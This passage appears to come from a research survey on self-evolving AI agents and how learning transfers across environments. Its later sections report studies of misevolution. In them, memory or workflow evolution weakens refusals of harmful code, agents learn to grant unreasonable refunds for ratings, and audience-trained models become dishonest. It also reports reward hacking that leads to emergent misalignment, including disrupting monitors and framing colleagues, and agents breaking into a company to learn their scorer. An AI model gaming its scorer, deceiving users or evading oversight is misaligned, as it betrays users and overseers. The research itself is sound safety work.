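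The filter program is an example of a learned assumption failing, but the pop-up would block even an agent that had learned nothing. The main results include no agent without skills, so we can't tell from them how much of each drop the skills caused. Indirectly, though, the pop-up seems to be mainly a general obstacle, because it cut success by similar proportions however often a method called its learned programs. On the old version with the pop-up, SkillWeaver called them 1.14 times per task and its success fell by 56%, ASI called them 0.29 times and fell by 54%, and WALT called them 0.21 times and fell by 46%. AWM, which has no programs to call, fell by 55%.

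Moving to the new version affected the methods less evenly. The success rate of SkillWeaver, which used learned programs the most, fell by about half, from 35.1% to 17.8%. The other three methods' success rates fell by 12% to 22%. Outdated skills would produce this pattern, but the four methods also run on different agent software, and only about 2% of SkillWeaver's calls on the new version registered as failures.

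Learning new skills on the new version of Magento did not greatly improve ASI's performance. With the altered appearance, the agent solved 35.1% of tasks using the new skills and 36.8% using the old ones. With the pop-up, it solved 14.9% and 16.7%, respectively. These small differences may be due to chance. The results suggest that outdated skills were not the main problem, but the comparison leaves out the new version without further changes, where new skills had the best chance of helping.

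In a method called MPCR, the agent keeps its old skills but proposes two actions at each step, checks whether each can work on the current page and then picks one. This raised ASI's average success rate from 37.9% to 41.3%, with the largest gain on the old version with the pop-up, from 26.7% to 33.2%. MPCR also improves the choice of ordinary clicks, so these gains do not show that the skills caused the earlier failures.

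### Clutter that harms only the agent with a playbook

*When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison with an agent that has learned nothing. The researchers added everyday clutter to tasks without changing the correct answers. In one version, the user's request contains background information, unneeded details or suggestions that the agent is free to ignore. In another, the files contain extra material, such as a worksheet that resembles the relevant one but covers a different case. The original worksheets stay intact. Automatic checks and a separate language model screened the additions, and people reviewed a sample.

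The most complete results are for ACE, a method that collects short rules in a playbook. ACE used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to go through 50 spreadsheet tasks three times, adding rules after each pass. Yu and colleagues then froze the playbook and tested the agent on 80 held-out tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three complete runs.

| Agent | Original tasks | Cluttered requests | Cluttered files |
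|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 79.6 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| Playbook learned from original tasks | 90.0 | 77.5 | 78.8 |

The agent without a playbook scored slightly higher with clutter than without it. The agent with the playbook lost 12.5 points with cluttered requests and 11.3 with cluttered files. Compared with the change in score for the agent without a playbook, these losses were 16.7 and 14.2 points, respectively, so transfer was negative with both kinds of clutter.

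In one task, the agent without a playbook succeeded despite the cluttered file. The agent with the playbook solved the original version in 21 steps but failed the cluttered one, submitting an answer after only 13 of its 40 allowed steps. Yu and colleagues think it acted on an assumption about the file that the extra material had made false. In the run they examined, clutter in the files caused the agent with the playbook to fail ten tasks it had solved without the clutter and to solve one it had failed.

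A rule can also do harm without being wrong. ACE's playbook told the agent to list every worksheet and compare the workbook's actual structure with the description before writing anything. On one task, the agent took 13 steps with the original request, but with the cluttered request, which gave it more to check, it used all 40 allowed steps without submitting an answer. The agent without a playbook solved the same cluttered task. Step or output limits ended four of the ten tasks lost to cluttered files and two of the eleven lost to cluttered requests.

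The same thing happened with another model and another set of tasks. In SkillFlow, which groups tasks by the workflow they share, GPT-5.2 solved 16 of 50 cluttered tasks without a playbook and 9 with one. Adding clutter made the playbook agent fail six tasks it had solved before, and the agent without a playbook solved all six.

These single cases are weak evidence, since an agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. The averages are better evidence, but they cover only one learning method on one set of tasks. On the same cluttered files and with the same model, the agent scored 82.5% without a skill, 87.5% with a skill from SkillOpt, and 81.7% with one from the method of Liu, Su and colleagues. SkillOpt's skill therefore kept much of its advantage. SkillOpt's validation check may have helped, since ACE adopts every change and uses validation scores only to choose the final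 version, but no experiment has isolated the check's effect.

Yu and colleagues also reversed the test by letting ACE learn from cluttered tasks and then giving it the original ones. It scored 74.6% after learning from cluttered requests and 74.2% after learning from cluttered files, both below the 79.6% it achieved with no playbook. From the cluttered files, the agent learned a rule to treat any worksheet the task doesn't name as a distraction and leave it alone. On one original task, it worked out the correct value but left it in a spare column because it treated the part of the workbook it had to change as off limits.

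The agent failed eleven of the original tasks when it used the playbook learned from cluttered files, but solved them with the playbook learned from the original tasks and with no playbook. In seven of those eleven failures, it cited a rule that came from the clutter. The playbook learned from cluttered requests had eight failures of this kind, and the agent cited no such rule in any of them, so these rules can't explain all the failures. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the rules caused the failures by removing them and repeating the tasks.

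The agent did worse on cluttered tasks with a playbook learned from the same kind of clutter than with the one learned from original tasks. It scored 71.3% versus 77.5% on cluttered requests, and 70.0% versus 78.8% on cluttered files. Adapting to clutter should have helped on these tasks, so learning from cluttered experience apparently produced worse rules in general, as well as rules that suited only clutter.

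Across six sets of tasks, learning from clean experience raised the average score by 2.6 to 6.5 points, depending on the method and model. Learning from noisy experience kept only 25.5% to 42.1% of that gain, depending on the kind of noise. The kinds of noise also included gaps in the logs and results attached to the wrong attempt. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, lost less from noisy experience. Its largest loss on the spreadsheet tasks was 6.3 points, compared with 15.8 for DeepSeek.

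### More tools and more agents to choose from

An agent can lose ability in a changed environment even if it has learned nothing that could mislead it. *EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured this by keeping an agent's tasks the same while expanding its harness, separately increasing the number of tools, written skills and specialist agents available to it. The experiments used 802 tasks, 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 specialist agents.

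To decide when each tool should arrive, Ke and colleagues counted how many tasks require it and introduced the most widely needed tools first. If r(c) is the stage at which tool c arrives and Cᵢ is the set of tools that task i requires, the task first appears at stage

tᵢ = max r(c), taken over all c in Cᵢ

This is the earliest stage at which the agent has everything it needs. At later stages, it faces the same task again with more tools, because it gets every tool released so far rather than a selection suited to the task. The procedure for skills and specialist agents is the same.

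In the main version of the test, each stage uses a new system with no memory of earlier stages. But performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1% with more tools, 13.8% with more skills and 46.4% with more specialist agents. Ke and colleagues call this harness-induced forgetting, although the agents' weights had not changed and everything they needed was still available.

A longer list of tools gives the agent more chances to choose the wrong one. An agent that needs a customer's address might find one search tool at an early stage and five at a later one, several with plausible descriptions. Specialist agents add another difficulty, because a lead agent with no tools of its own must decide which specialist to ask, explain the task and combine the answers. This may be why specialist agents caused the largest drop, but the 46.4% figure is not directly comparable with the other two because the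 lead agent's job is different.

These results matter for research on bias mainly because they show that a change of environment can hurt performance without any learning. This loss is a(∅, E) − a(∅, E′). A self-evolving agent that gets 12% worse after its owner installs new tools may therefore have no environment-specific bias.

Stored lessons can add to the problem. An agent that learned when it had few tools may keep following a workaround after a better tool arrives. Ke and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which agents learn at each stage as the harness grows, carrying their memories, skills or prompts forward. Compared with agents that learned in a harness containing only what each task needs, these agents did 3.3% worse when skills were added, 2.2% worse with added tools and 1.2% worse with added agents. These drops reflect both outdated lessons and the difficulty of choosing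 from a longer list, and the comparison can't separate the two.

### Skills from another line of business

The changes described so far do not alter the task itself. In *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent can also learn in one business setting and work in another. The benchmark has 240 tasks in 24 groups, covering customer records, business planning systems, finance, healthcare, law and data work. Each group has five training tasks and five test tasks that share one environment, such as a medical-records system.

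Each group follows one company's internal rules, which the agent could not know beforehand. For instance, a company might exclude certain sponsors or set its own expiry date for invoices. Each training task reveals some of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways, such as requiring a priority rule and an exclusion rule that never appeared together in training. A program checks the answers, so each error can be traced to a particular broken rule.

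Zhou, Liu and colleagues compared three ways of learning skills. In learning from examples, the agent sees the training questions with their correct answers. In learning by reflection, it sees the questions and the scores of its own attempts, but not the answers. In the third method, it sees only the questions. They tested four combinations of model and harness, and also ran each one without learned skills as a baseline.

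Within a group, all forms of learning could help, and the largest gain was 16.44 percentage points. Learning from examples was the most reliable. Every agent still scored far below the 91.6% achieved by an agent with full information about the rules.

To study transfer, the researchers gave agents skills learned in one domain and tested the agents in another. The results form a matrix, with a row for each learning domain and a column for each test domain. Diagonal cells show results when the two domains are the same. A negative number off the diagonal means that agents did worse with a skill from another domain than with no skill.

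Skills learned from examples overfitted the group they came from and sometimes did harm in others, while skills learned by reflection transferred more robustly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues compare this to the difference between supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates correct answers, and reinforcement learning.

A correct answer can reveal a company's convention. If the answer omits an excluded sponsor, for example, the agent can write a rule to leave it out. An agent that sees only a low score has to work out which step went wrong, and may end up with more general advice about what to check. This could plausibly explain why reflection transferred better, but the agents may also have learned less from it, since a skill that contains fewer of a company's rules has fewer to misapply. Comparing the two methods at equal gains within the original group would help distinguish these explanations.

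The researchers' selection of groups also favours learning from examples. They kept a group only if a test agent scored about 40% to 60% without training and improved by about 10 to 30 points after learning from examples. The method's reliability within a group is therefore partly a result of this selection. The selection may also exaggerate how poorly the method transfers, by favouring groups whose special rules are easy to extract from the answers.

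A skill that encodes one company's private rule should not be expected to help at another company. Labeling a skill with the company or record system it belongs to could keep the agent from applying it elsewhere, but would not make the skill more general.

### Sound advice that depends on the amount of noise

Some advice depends on the environment even though it names no company, file or website. For example, HyperAgents stored a rule in *RecurSciBench* to submit the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best. The standard error estimates how much a score would vary by chance from one sample to another. Statisticians often give the same advice, because a complicated model can look better than it is by fitting random noise in the data.

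A calculation with invented numbers shows how the rule can mislead. Suppose a simple model is right in 70% of all cases and a complex one in 73%. The agent doesn't know this and tests each on its own sample of 100 validation cases. The standard error of the complex model's score is

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 100) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. Under the rule, the agent submits the complex model only if it beats the simple one by more than this. That happens about 41% of the time. If the agent just submitted whichever model scored higher, it would choose the better one about 68% of the time.

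With 2,500 validation cases per model, the standard error shrinks to 0.9 points, and the rule leads to the better model about 95% of the time. The rule and the models are the same in both settings, but with fewer cases a real three-point advantage usually counts as a tie. An agent that found the rule reliable with plenty of data could therefore choose the worse model when data are scarce.

The rule can also help when validation scores are noisy. If the agent has tried many complex models and kept the one with the best validation score, that score is probably too high, and a simpler model may be a better choice. Whether the rule helps depends on how noisy the scores are and how often added complexity really improves performance. HyperAgents' small decline in the life sciences could have causes other than this rule.

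### Moving a skill to another model

Learned skills sometimes carry over well to other models. *CoEvoSkills* reports that skills developed with one company's model also helped models from other companies. The *DarwinX* harness likewise helped both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Such results are useful to anyone who wants to keep a skill when a better model appears. They also show that the skill is more than a prompt that suits one particular model.

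But transferring a skill to another model doesn't test whether it works in another environment. The environment stays the same, so the skill's assumptions about it remain true. If a skill includes the instruction to look for a company's prices in column F, any competent model can use it on that company's files, but every model that follows it will look in the wrong place when another company uses column D.

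A skill can therefore transfer to every available model and still have a strong environment-specific bias. The spreadsheet skill Gemini used, with its rule to write fixed values instead of formulas, would probably help other models too if the same verifier scored them. A better model might notice more often that a rule doesn't fit, but it might also follow a bad rule more faithfully.

A skill may fail with a new model because the model cannot carry out the instructions, never loads the skill, or can already do what the skill teaches. None of these causes would show that the skill depends on its original environment.

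## How environments shape judgement and conduct

An environment can change how sensibly an agent weighs its options and how it treats the people involved without lowering its success rate, which measures only task completion. For example, practice on harmless programming tasks has made agents more willing to write harmful code.

### Judgement after a simulated life

*Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for simulating societies of agents. The framework keeps each agent's memory separate from its underlying model, instructions and tools, so researchers can move the memory to another environment and see what changes.

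The agents, which all ran on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, first took part in one of two simulations. In OASIS, a simulated social network similar to X, one influential account posted and 110 followers responded over ten rounds. In EconAgent, 100 agents decided how much to work and spend over 240 simulated months. The agents then took a test of 30 cognitive biases with their memories intact. For each bias, the test compares answers to two versions of a decision, only one of which is designed to trigger the bias. The shift in each bias is the score with the simulation memories minus the score with an empty memory.

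After life on social media, agents showed more hyperbolic discounting (an excessive preference for immediate rewards) and more in-group bias. After economic life, they showed a stronger endowment effect (valuing things more because they owned them), less loss aversion, and less survivorship bias (judging by successes and overlooking failures). Kuroki and colleagues count these five among the largest shifts. They chart the sizes and mark the differences that are significant at the 1% level.

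They suggest that agents learned from social media to value quick reactions and group identity, and that regular gains and losses made agents less sensitive to losing. These explanations fit the directions of the shifts, but the experiment did not test them. Thirty biases and two kinds of memory give 60 comparisons, so a 1% threshold would produce about 0.6 false alarms by chance.

The larger uncertainty is whether the shifts would recur. The experiment was repeated three times with different random seeds, which, according to the settings, change the order of the answer options. Agreement among the repetitions is therefore weak evidence that a different ten rounds of social media would have the same effect. The experiment also didn't test an equally long memory with irrelevant contents, although the difference between the two lives suggests that the contents mattered. The results come from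 one small model, and a stronger one might be unaffected by memories irrelevant to the question.

These shifts are not quite environment-specific biases in the sense defined earlier, because the agents only kept a record of what had happened and no score was used to select them. Two of the five may even be improvements, since less loss aversion and less survivorship bias can mean better judgement.

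In another experiment, 50 agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo alternated between a simulated stock market and the social network, where the topic was Amazon's new physical shops. They placed 6.1% more buy orders and 8.5% fewer sell orders for a technology stock than agents that only traded. Some also posted about Amazon from a stock trader's viewpoint. But the technology stock's price rose less than it did without the social network, so a shift in individual judgement does not reliably predict the effect on a whole market.

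### Harmless practice and weaker safeguards

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) define misevolution as self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful results. They looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps and model calls that produces an answer).

One formulation of the designer's goal is to find an update method that maximises total performance over the practice tasks. If those tasks are all ordinary programming problems, an agent that would refuse to write malicious software can earn the same total as one that would agree, so the feedback does not favour the safer agent.

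Absolute-Zero is a method in which a language model invents coding tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. Every Absolute-Zero model tested gave fewer safe responses after this training. The decline was gradual over runs of 200 training steps, with safety tested every ten steps. The self-written training data contained no openly harmful material. A short round of safety training then raised one 7-billion-parameter model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute-Zero training. Some of the starting models were base versions, which usually have little training in refusing requests, so finished assistants may not decline by the same amount.

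Two other experiments used RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code. In the memory experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing bugs from SWE-bench Verified and storing strategies. In the workflow experiment, a method called AFlow, running on Qwen2.5-72B, spent 20 iterations improving a workflow for short programming problems. The table shows the results in percent. The last column shows results for the evolved agent with an added instruction to treat memories only as references or to consider safety when it combines answers.

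| What evolved | Outcome | Before | After | After, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

With stored strategies, the coding agent refused far less often, but a quarter of the requests led to neither a refusal nor working harmful code, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in harm. As in the Shachi experiment, the agent used for comparison had no memory. The drop may therefore not depend on learning from experience, since any long block of coding advice might make the next request look like another routine job.

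The workflow result may have a simpler explanation. The final workflow writes three answers independently and then picks one, and Shao and colleagues found that this last step could favour a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful. Suppose each answer is a refusal with probability 0.363, the rate before evolution, and the last step picks a refusal only when all three answers are refusals. The workflow would then refuse with probability 0.363³, or about 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, since a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again. But the calculation shows how preferring the most complete answer, a sensible rule for programming, can remove most refusals without any change to the model.

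In the tool experiment, agents faced 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second involved a security risk. On average across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The tool itself was vulnerable in 34.5% of cases, and in another 31% the agent used a sound tool carelessly. Measuring how much of this came from reusing tools would also require the failure rate of agents that faced the second task with no stored tool.

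In one hand-written case, an agent created a tool that removes personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient in medical records. The code had no errors, but its list of private details was suited to customer data and was incomplete for medical records.

### Refunds and high ratings

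An agent with memory can also learn to please whoever rates it. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to associate refunds with high ratings. That one success was apparently enough to change its behaviour, whereas the decline from weight training was gradual. This result comes from a single simulation, and ten requests give only a rough measure of safety.

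A larger test used 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote each agent's history themselves so that a shortcut had earned good feedback, then presented a request where that shortcut would harm the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent that had earned good feedback for reassuring people told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across seven models, agents made the harmful choice in 71.8% of cases on average, but never made it when they had no memory. Telling agents to treat the memories only as references lowered the rate to 51.4%.

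The comparison with no memory is strong evidence that the histories caused the harmful choices. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the 71.8% does not estimate how often agents will fail in practice. In a real shop, managers might notice the cost of needless refunds and correct the agent before the habit formed.

### Winning customers, votes and attention

Companies have a reason to train models on what audiences prefer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects honesty. Their models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated audiences of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages and chose one.

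They trained two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model imitates the message that most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. If m is the winning message, a is the product or article and tᵢ is the comment of audience member i, text feedback minimises

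−log p(m | a) − Σ log p(tᵢ | a, both messages)

averaged over the training examples. Neither term checks whether the message is true. The prompts did tell the models to stay truthful.

GPT-4o then examined messages about products, candidates and articles that the models had not seen in training. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before training, after rejection fine-tuning and after text feedback.

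| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 → 1.43, 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.41, 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 → 30.01, 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.45, 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 → 6.97, 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41, 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 → 3.97, 4.79 | 7.78 → 6.64, 5.53 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60 → 1.69, 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.24, 1.37 |

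The problems increased in nine of the ten pairings of model and problem. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell even though the model's posts became more popular. The false claims were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article gave the toll as at least 78.

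El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which can seem large when the starting rate is low. The largest, 188.6%, is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 if the model wrote one for each of the 1,024 test articles. Some of their headline figures also combine different runs. The 4.9-point gain in votes came from Llama with text feedback, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation reported alongside it came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Using figures from the same run leads to the same conclusion, since Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2% in the run that gained 4.9 points.

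Winning and dishonesty are less closely linked than the idea of a bargain suggests. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales win rate was only 0.08 percentage points above an even split, yet its misrepresentations rose by more than half. With text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of sales comparisons against its untrained version, but the share of its pitches containing a misrepresentation rose by only 0.32 percentage points. Even if every additional false pitch had won because it was false, this would explain little of Llama's gain. Dishonesty seems to have been mostly a side effect of a more persuasive style.

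People also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the training had not just exploited quirks of GPT-4o-mini. El and Zou tested each model only on the kind of message it had trained to write, so the results do not show how far the dishonesty would spread. A model that exaggerates in advertisements might still answer a factual question honestly.

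### What a model could learn from a scorer it can fool

The simulated audiences rewarded messages they liked without checking the facts. Reward hacking fools a scorer more directly, as when an agent makes a program's tests report success although the program does not work. Training that rewards this could teach the agent several things.

An agent rewarded for exploiting a flaw in its training environment could learn a narrow trick that works only where the same flaw exists. It could also learn a general habit of working out how each task is scored and aiming for the score. Or it could become worse in ways unrelated to scoring, which researchers call emergent misalignment. All three would look the same in the training environment but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

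| What the agent learned | A new task with the same flaw | A task with a different flaw | A situation with no score to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow trick | Exploits the flaw | Works honestly | Acts as before |
| A habit of seeking the score | Exploits the flaw | Looks for the new flaw | Acts as before |
| A wider disposition | Exploits the flaw | Probably looks for the new flaw | Acts worse than before |

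Under GRPO, a model that succeeds with one exploit will use it more. If the exploit works on every problem, the model can memorise it without reasoning about the scorer. When the flaws vary, the model has to find a new one each time, so a habit of seeking the score becomes more useful.

Training never rewards misconduct outside the task, so a wider tendency to misbehave needs further explanation. The usual one depends on what the model already associates with cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute think the model may generalise from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If so, the effect should depend on whether the model sees the exploit as wrong, and whether it has a stable enough idea of itself to draw conclusions about its own character.

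### The Anthropic result and a British reproduction

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce a result from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. By their account, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models behaved badly in unrelated tests after learning reward hacking in Anthropic's own coding environments. Those models had learned about the exploits beforehand, either from hints in the prompt or from synthetic documents added to their training. The documents alone did not raise Anthropic's measure of misalignment, which suggests that the harm came from the later RL.

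Outsiders could not check this directly because they had neither the Claude models nor Anthropic's environments. Golechha and colleagues therefore used four open models, Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). They chose programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, and left three flaws in the testing software. Passing the tests earned most of the reward, whether or not the program worked.

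In one version, the prompt described the flaws in plain English and told the model not to use them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic news articles, research papers and blog posts that described the exploits, and the later prompts did not mention them. When the prompt described the flaws, all four models learned to hack in most runs. When only the documents described them, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

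The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses in four tests. It includes every document run in which the model learned to hack, and the most misaligned prompted runs without a KL penalty (a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour).

| Source of knowledge | Model | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
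| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Some of these rates are alarming, but they vary widely. The model from the first Olmo 7B document run framed a colleague in 65% of cases but gave misaligned answers to general questions only 2.5% of the time. A model with a thoroughly bad character should misbehave more widely than that. The second run differed only in its random seed and reached 39% on the same test, so chance in training matters a great deal.

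Golechha and colleagues also report a combined score, which is 12.8% for the most misaligned document run. This equals the sum of the run's four rates divided by six, although they say they dropped two of the six original tests. Dividing by four would give 19.3%. The other combined scores for these runs follow the same pattern, so the published scores appear to understate the average on the four tests they kept.

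To separate the effect of hacking from that of RL in general, the researchers repeated the training with the flaws removed. In the document version, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned after learning to hack than after this honest training. The evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker, even though its misalignment rates were higher, because honest training had also made it slightly more misaligned. The documents themselves raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any RL, contrary to what Anthropic had found. Someone who compared only the original and final models would therefore attribute some of the documents' effect to reward hacking.

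### Hacking without wider misalignment

Another group of researchers used RL alone. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and another large open model, Kimi K2.5, in a wide variety of coding environments with flawed scoring, and provided no documents about the flaws. Both models discovered exploits during training and used them often, but they showed almost no increase in misalignment on the tests Anthropic had used.

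The models learned something broader than one trick, since they also attempted exploits in unfamiliar environments, especially programming tasks and tasks where the scoring was easy to guess. But they often tried one idea and stopped, even when a little more searching would have revealed a better one. A strong general drive to maximise the score should have made them more persistent. The results are consistent with the models having learned a collection of reusable tricks and some inclination to use them.

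A preference for the score could still matter outside a laboratory. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to learn how their scorer worked. This apparent motive resembles a habit of seeking the score, but it does not show that reward hacking in training was the cause.

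### Which differences in training might matter

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single explanation is secure.

| | Anthropic | Golechha and colleagues | RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 |
| Knowledge of exploits before RL | Prompts or documents | Prompts, documents or both | None provided |
| Environments | The company's own coding tasks | Contest problems with three flaws | Many coding environments with varied flaws |
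| Misalignment beyond hacking | Strong | Uneven | Almost none |

Documents about reward hacking are one possible cause of misalignment. They may teach a model that different exploits belong to a single kind of behaviour, and perhaps that a certain kind of AI system engages in it. When the model later finds an exploit, RL could strengthen that whole idea. But the documents can't be necessary, because Golechha and colleagues also found some misalignment when only the prompt described the exploits.

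The study's most misaligned runs came from accidentally using both documents and prompts. With this combination, Olmo 7B framed a colleague in up to 71% of cases, but GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned.

The models' earlier training is another possible explanation. OpenAI had already fully trained GPT-OSS as an assistant. In the document runs, the Olmo models started without any such training and then received only brief training in following instructions. In the prompted runs, Olmo started from a version that had already learned to follow instructions. Olmo 7B's higher rates in the document runs could therefore come from the documents, the less extensively trained starting model, or both. The RL settings also differed, because the models in the document runs needed more exploration to discover the exploits.

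Both models in that experiment became broadly misaligned when they learned by imitation from examples of insecure code, so an inability to become misaligned does not explain the results with RL alone. It may matter that imitation makes a model copy text it would not have written, while RL reinforces text the model produced itself.

The effect of exploit variety is harder to interpret. Golechha and colleagues expect more variety to produce more misalignment, because a model that can't memorise its exploits must learn something general about seeking reward. However, the experiment with RL alone had more varied flaws and showed less misalignment. Perhaps varied exploits teach the model separate skills, while constantly repeating a few simple ones changes how it represents itself. It is just as possible that the training was too short, or that the flaws varied less than they appeared to.

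The KL penalty may also affect the result. With a stronger penalty, Olmo 32B was less misaligned, and it more often wrote reasoning that seemed to be about solving the problem honestly before using an exploit. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that never reasons about the exploit may have memorised it, and so learns less about itself from using it. The pattern did not hold for Olmo 7B, whose combined misalignment score was 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it. The penalty also can't explain why there was almost no misalignment after RL alone, because that training did not use one.

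Some of the disagreement could come from how the tests were scored. Golechha and colleagues found that Anthropic's original criteria counted confused, evasive or garbled answers from open models as misaligned. They switched to a stricter judge that counts only clear signs of bad intent, such as deliberate harm or seeking power. This makes their positive results more convincing, but their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

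A more revealing test would be to change whether using the exploit is disobedient. Inoculation prompting does this by telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. If a model becomes misaligned because it concludes that it is bad, permission to hack should remove the reason for that conclusion. According to later researchers, inoculation prompting reduced misalignment at Anthropic, as did preventing the hacking and adding more varied safety training.

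Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt with Olmo 7B, ranging from a request to hack to a warning that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack with all of them, fastest when told to hack and slowest when told not to. The effects on misalignment were less clear than those Anthropic found, but these runs used a KL penalty, which may have hidden a difference. The group that used RL alone told its models, in very strong terms, that hacking was evil. The models hacked less for a short time and then resumed, and their results on tests of wider misconduct barely changed. At least in these models, then, learning a forbidden exploit need not lead to wider misconduct.

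## How to test whether learning carries beyond the training environment

An agent's score can rise after a round of learning because the agent remembers the answers, because the later tasks happened to be easier, or because someone ran the experiment several times and kept the best result. None of these gains would last in a new environment, so a test of transfer has to rule out each of these explanations. The experimenter has to plan the test before learning starts, because a task the agent has already learned from can't serve as a final test.

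### The steps and what each one excludes

| Step | Rival explanation that it excludes |
|---|---|
| 1. State the change that the learning should survive | The experimenter picked a flattering comparison after seeing the results |
| 2. Keep separate tasks for learning, for choosing between versions and for the final test | The agent memorised answers, or the chosen version was just lucky |
| 3. Run the same agent without the learning on every test | The test tasks are easier or harder than the training tasks |
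| 4. Freeze the weights, memory and skills before the final test | The agent learned from the test itself |
| 5. Test on new tasks, then in changed environments | The gain depends on something that all the training tasks share |
| 6. Repeat the learning with other random seeds and task orders | One run or one sequence of tasks was lucky |
| 7. Remove or alter one suspected cue at a time | Some other difference between the environments caused the loss |

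For the spreadsheet agent, the claim in step 1 might be that its skills still raise success by at least five points after someone renames the sheets. Unlike "the skills generalise", this claim specifies what to change, what to compare and how large an effect would count. The altered tasks must still be solvable, as they were in SkillShift-Bench.

Step 2 needs three sets of tasks because any score used to choose a version becomes part of the learning. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided 97 banking tasks this way. It used 50 to evolve the agents, 20 to choose which versions to keep, and the remaining 27 only to test the original and final agents.

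*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) makes two comparisons at step 3. Comparing the evolved agent with one that goes through the same tasks but keeps nothing shows what the whole learning procedure achieved. Switching off the evolved agent's stored skill during the test shows how much of the gain depends on that skill. The agent that keeps nothing also helps check whether a drop in score is due to forgetting. When the researchers gave it the same test at two different points, it scored lower the second time in 23.6% of cases, even though it had nothing to forget.

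Step 4 tests a read-only copy of whatever the agent has stored. The original can keep learning afterwards, but it never receives the test results.

Step 7 is the only one that can identify a cause, but removing one thing at a time can mislead if several things work together. Wang and colleagues split the changes in some evolved harnesses into two parts and installed each part alone in the original agent. In one banking case, the original succeeded in 27.4% of attempts, one part alone raised this to 34.4%, and both parts together reached only 32.6%. In a case using terminal tasks, the original scored 69.9%. Each part alone scored lower, at 69.1% and 68.0%, but the two together scored 72.6%, so testing them only separately would have suggested that neither was useful.

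### Forward and backward transfer

Suppose an agent learns in environments 1, 2, …, T, one after another. Let a(i, j) be its success rate in environment j after it has finished learning in environment i, and a(0, j) its rate there before any learning. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on an environment where the agent has not yet trained:

forward transfer to j = a(j − 1, j) − a(0, j)

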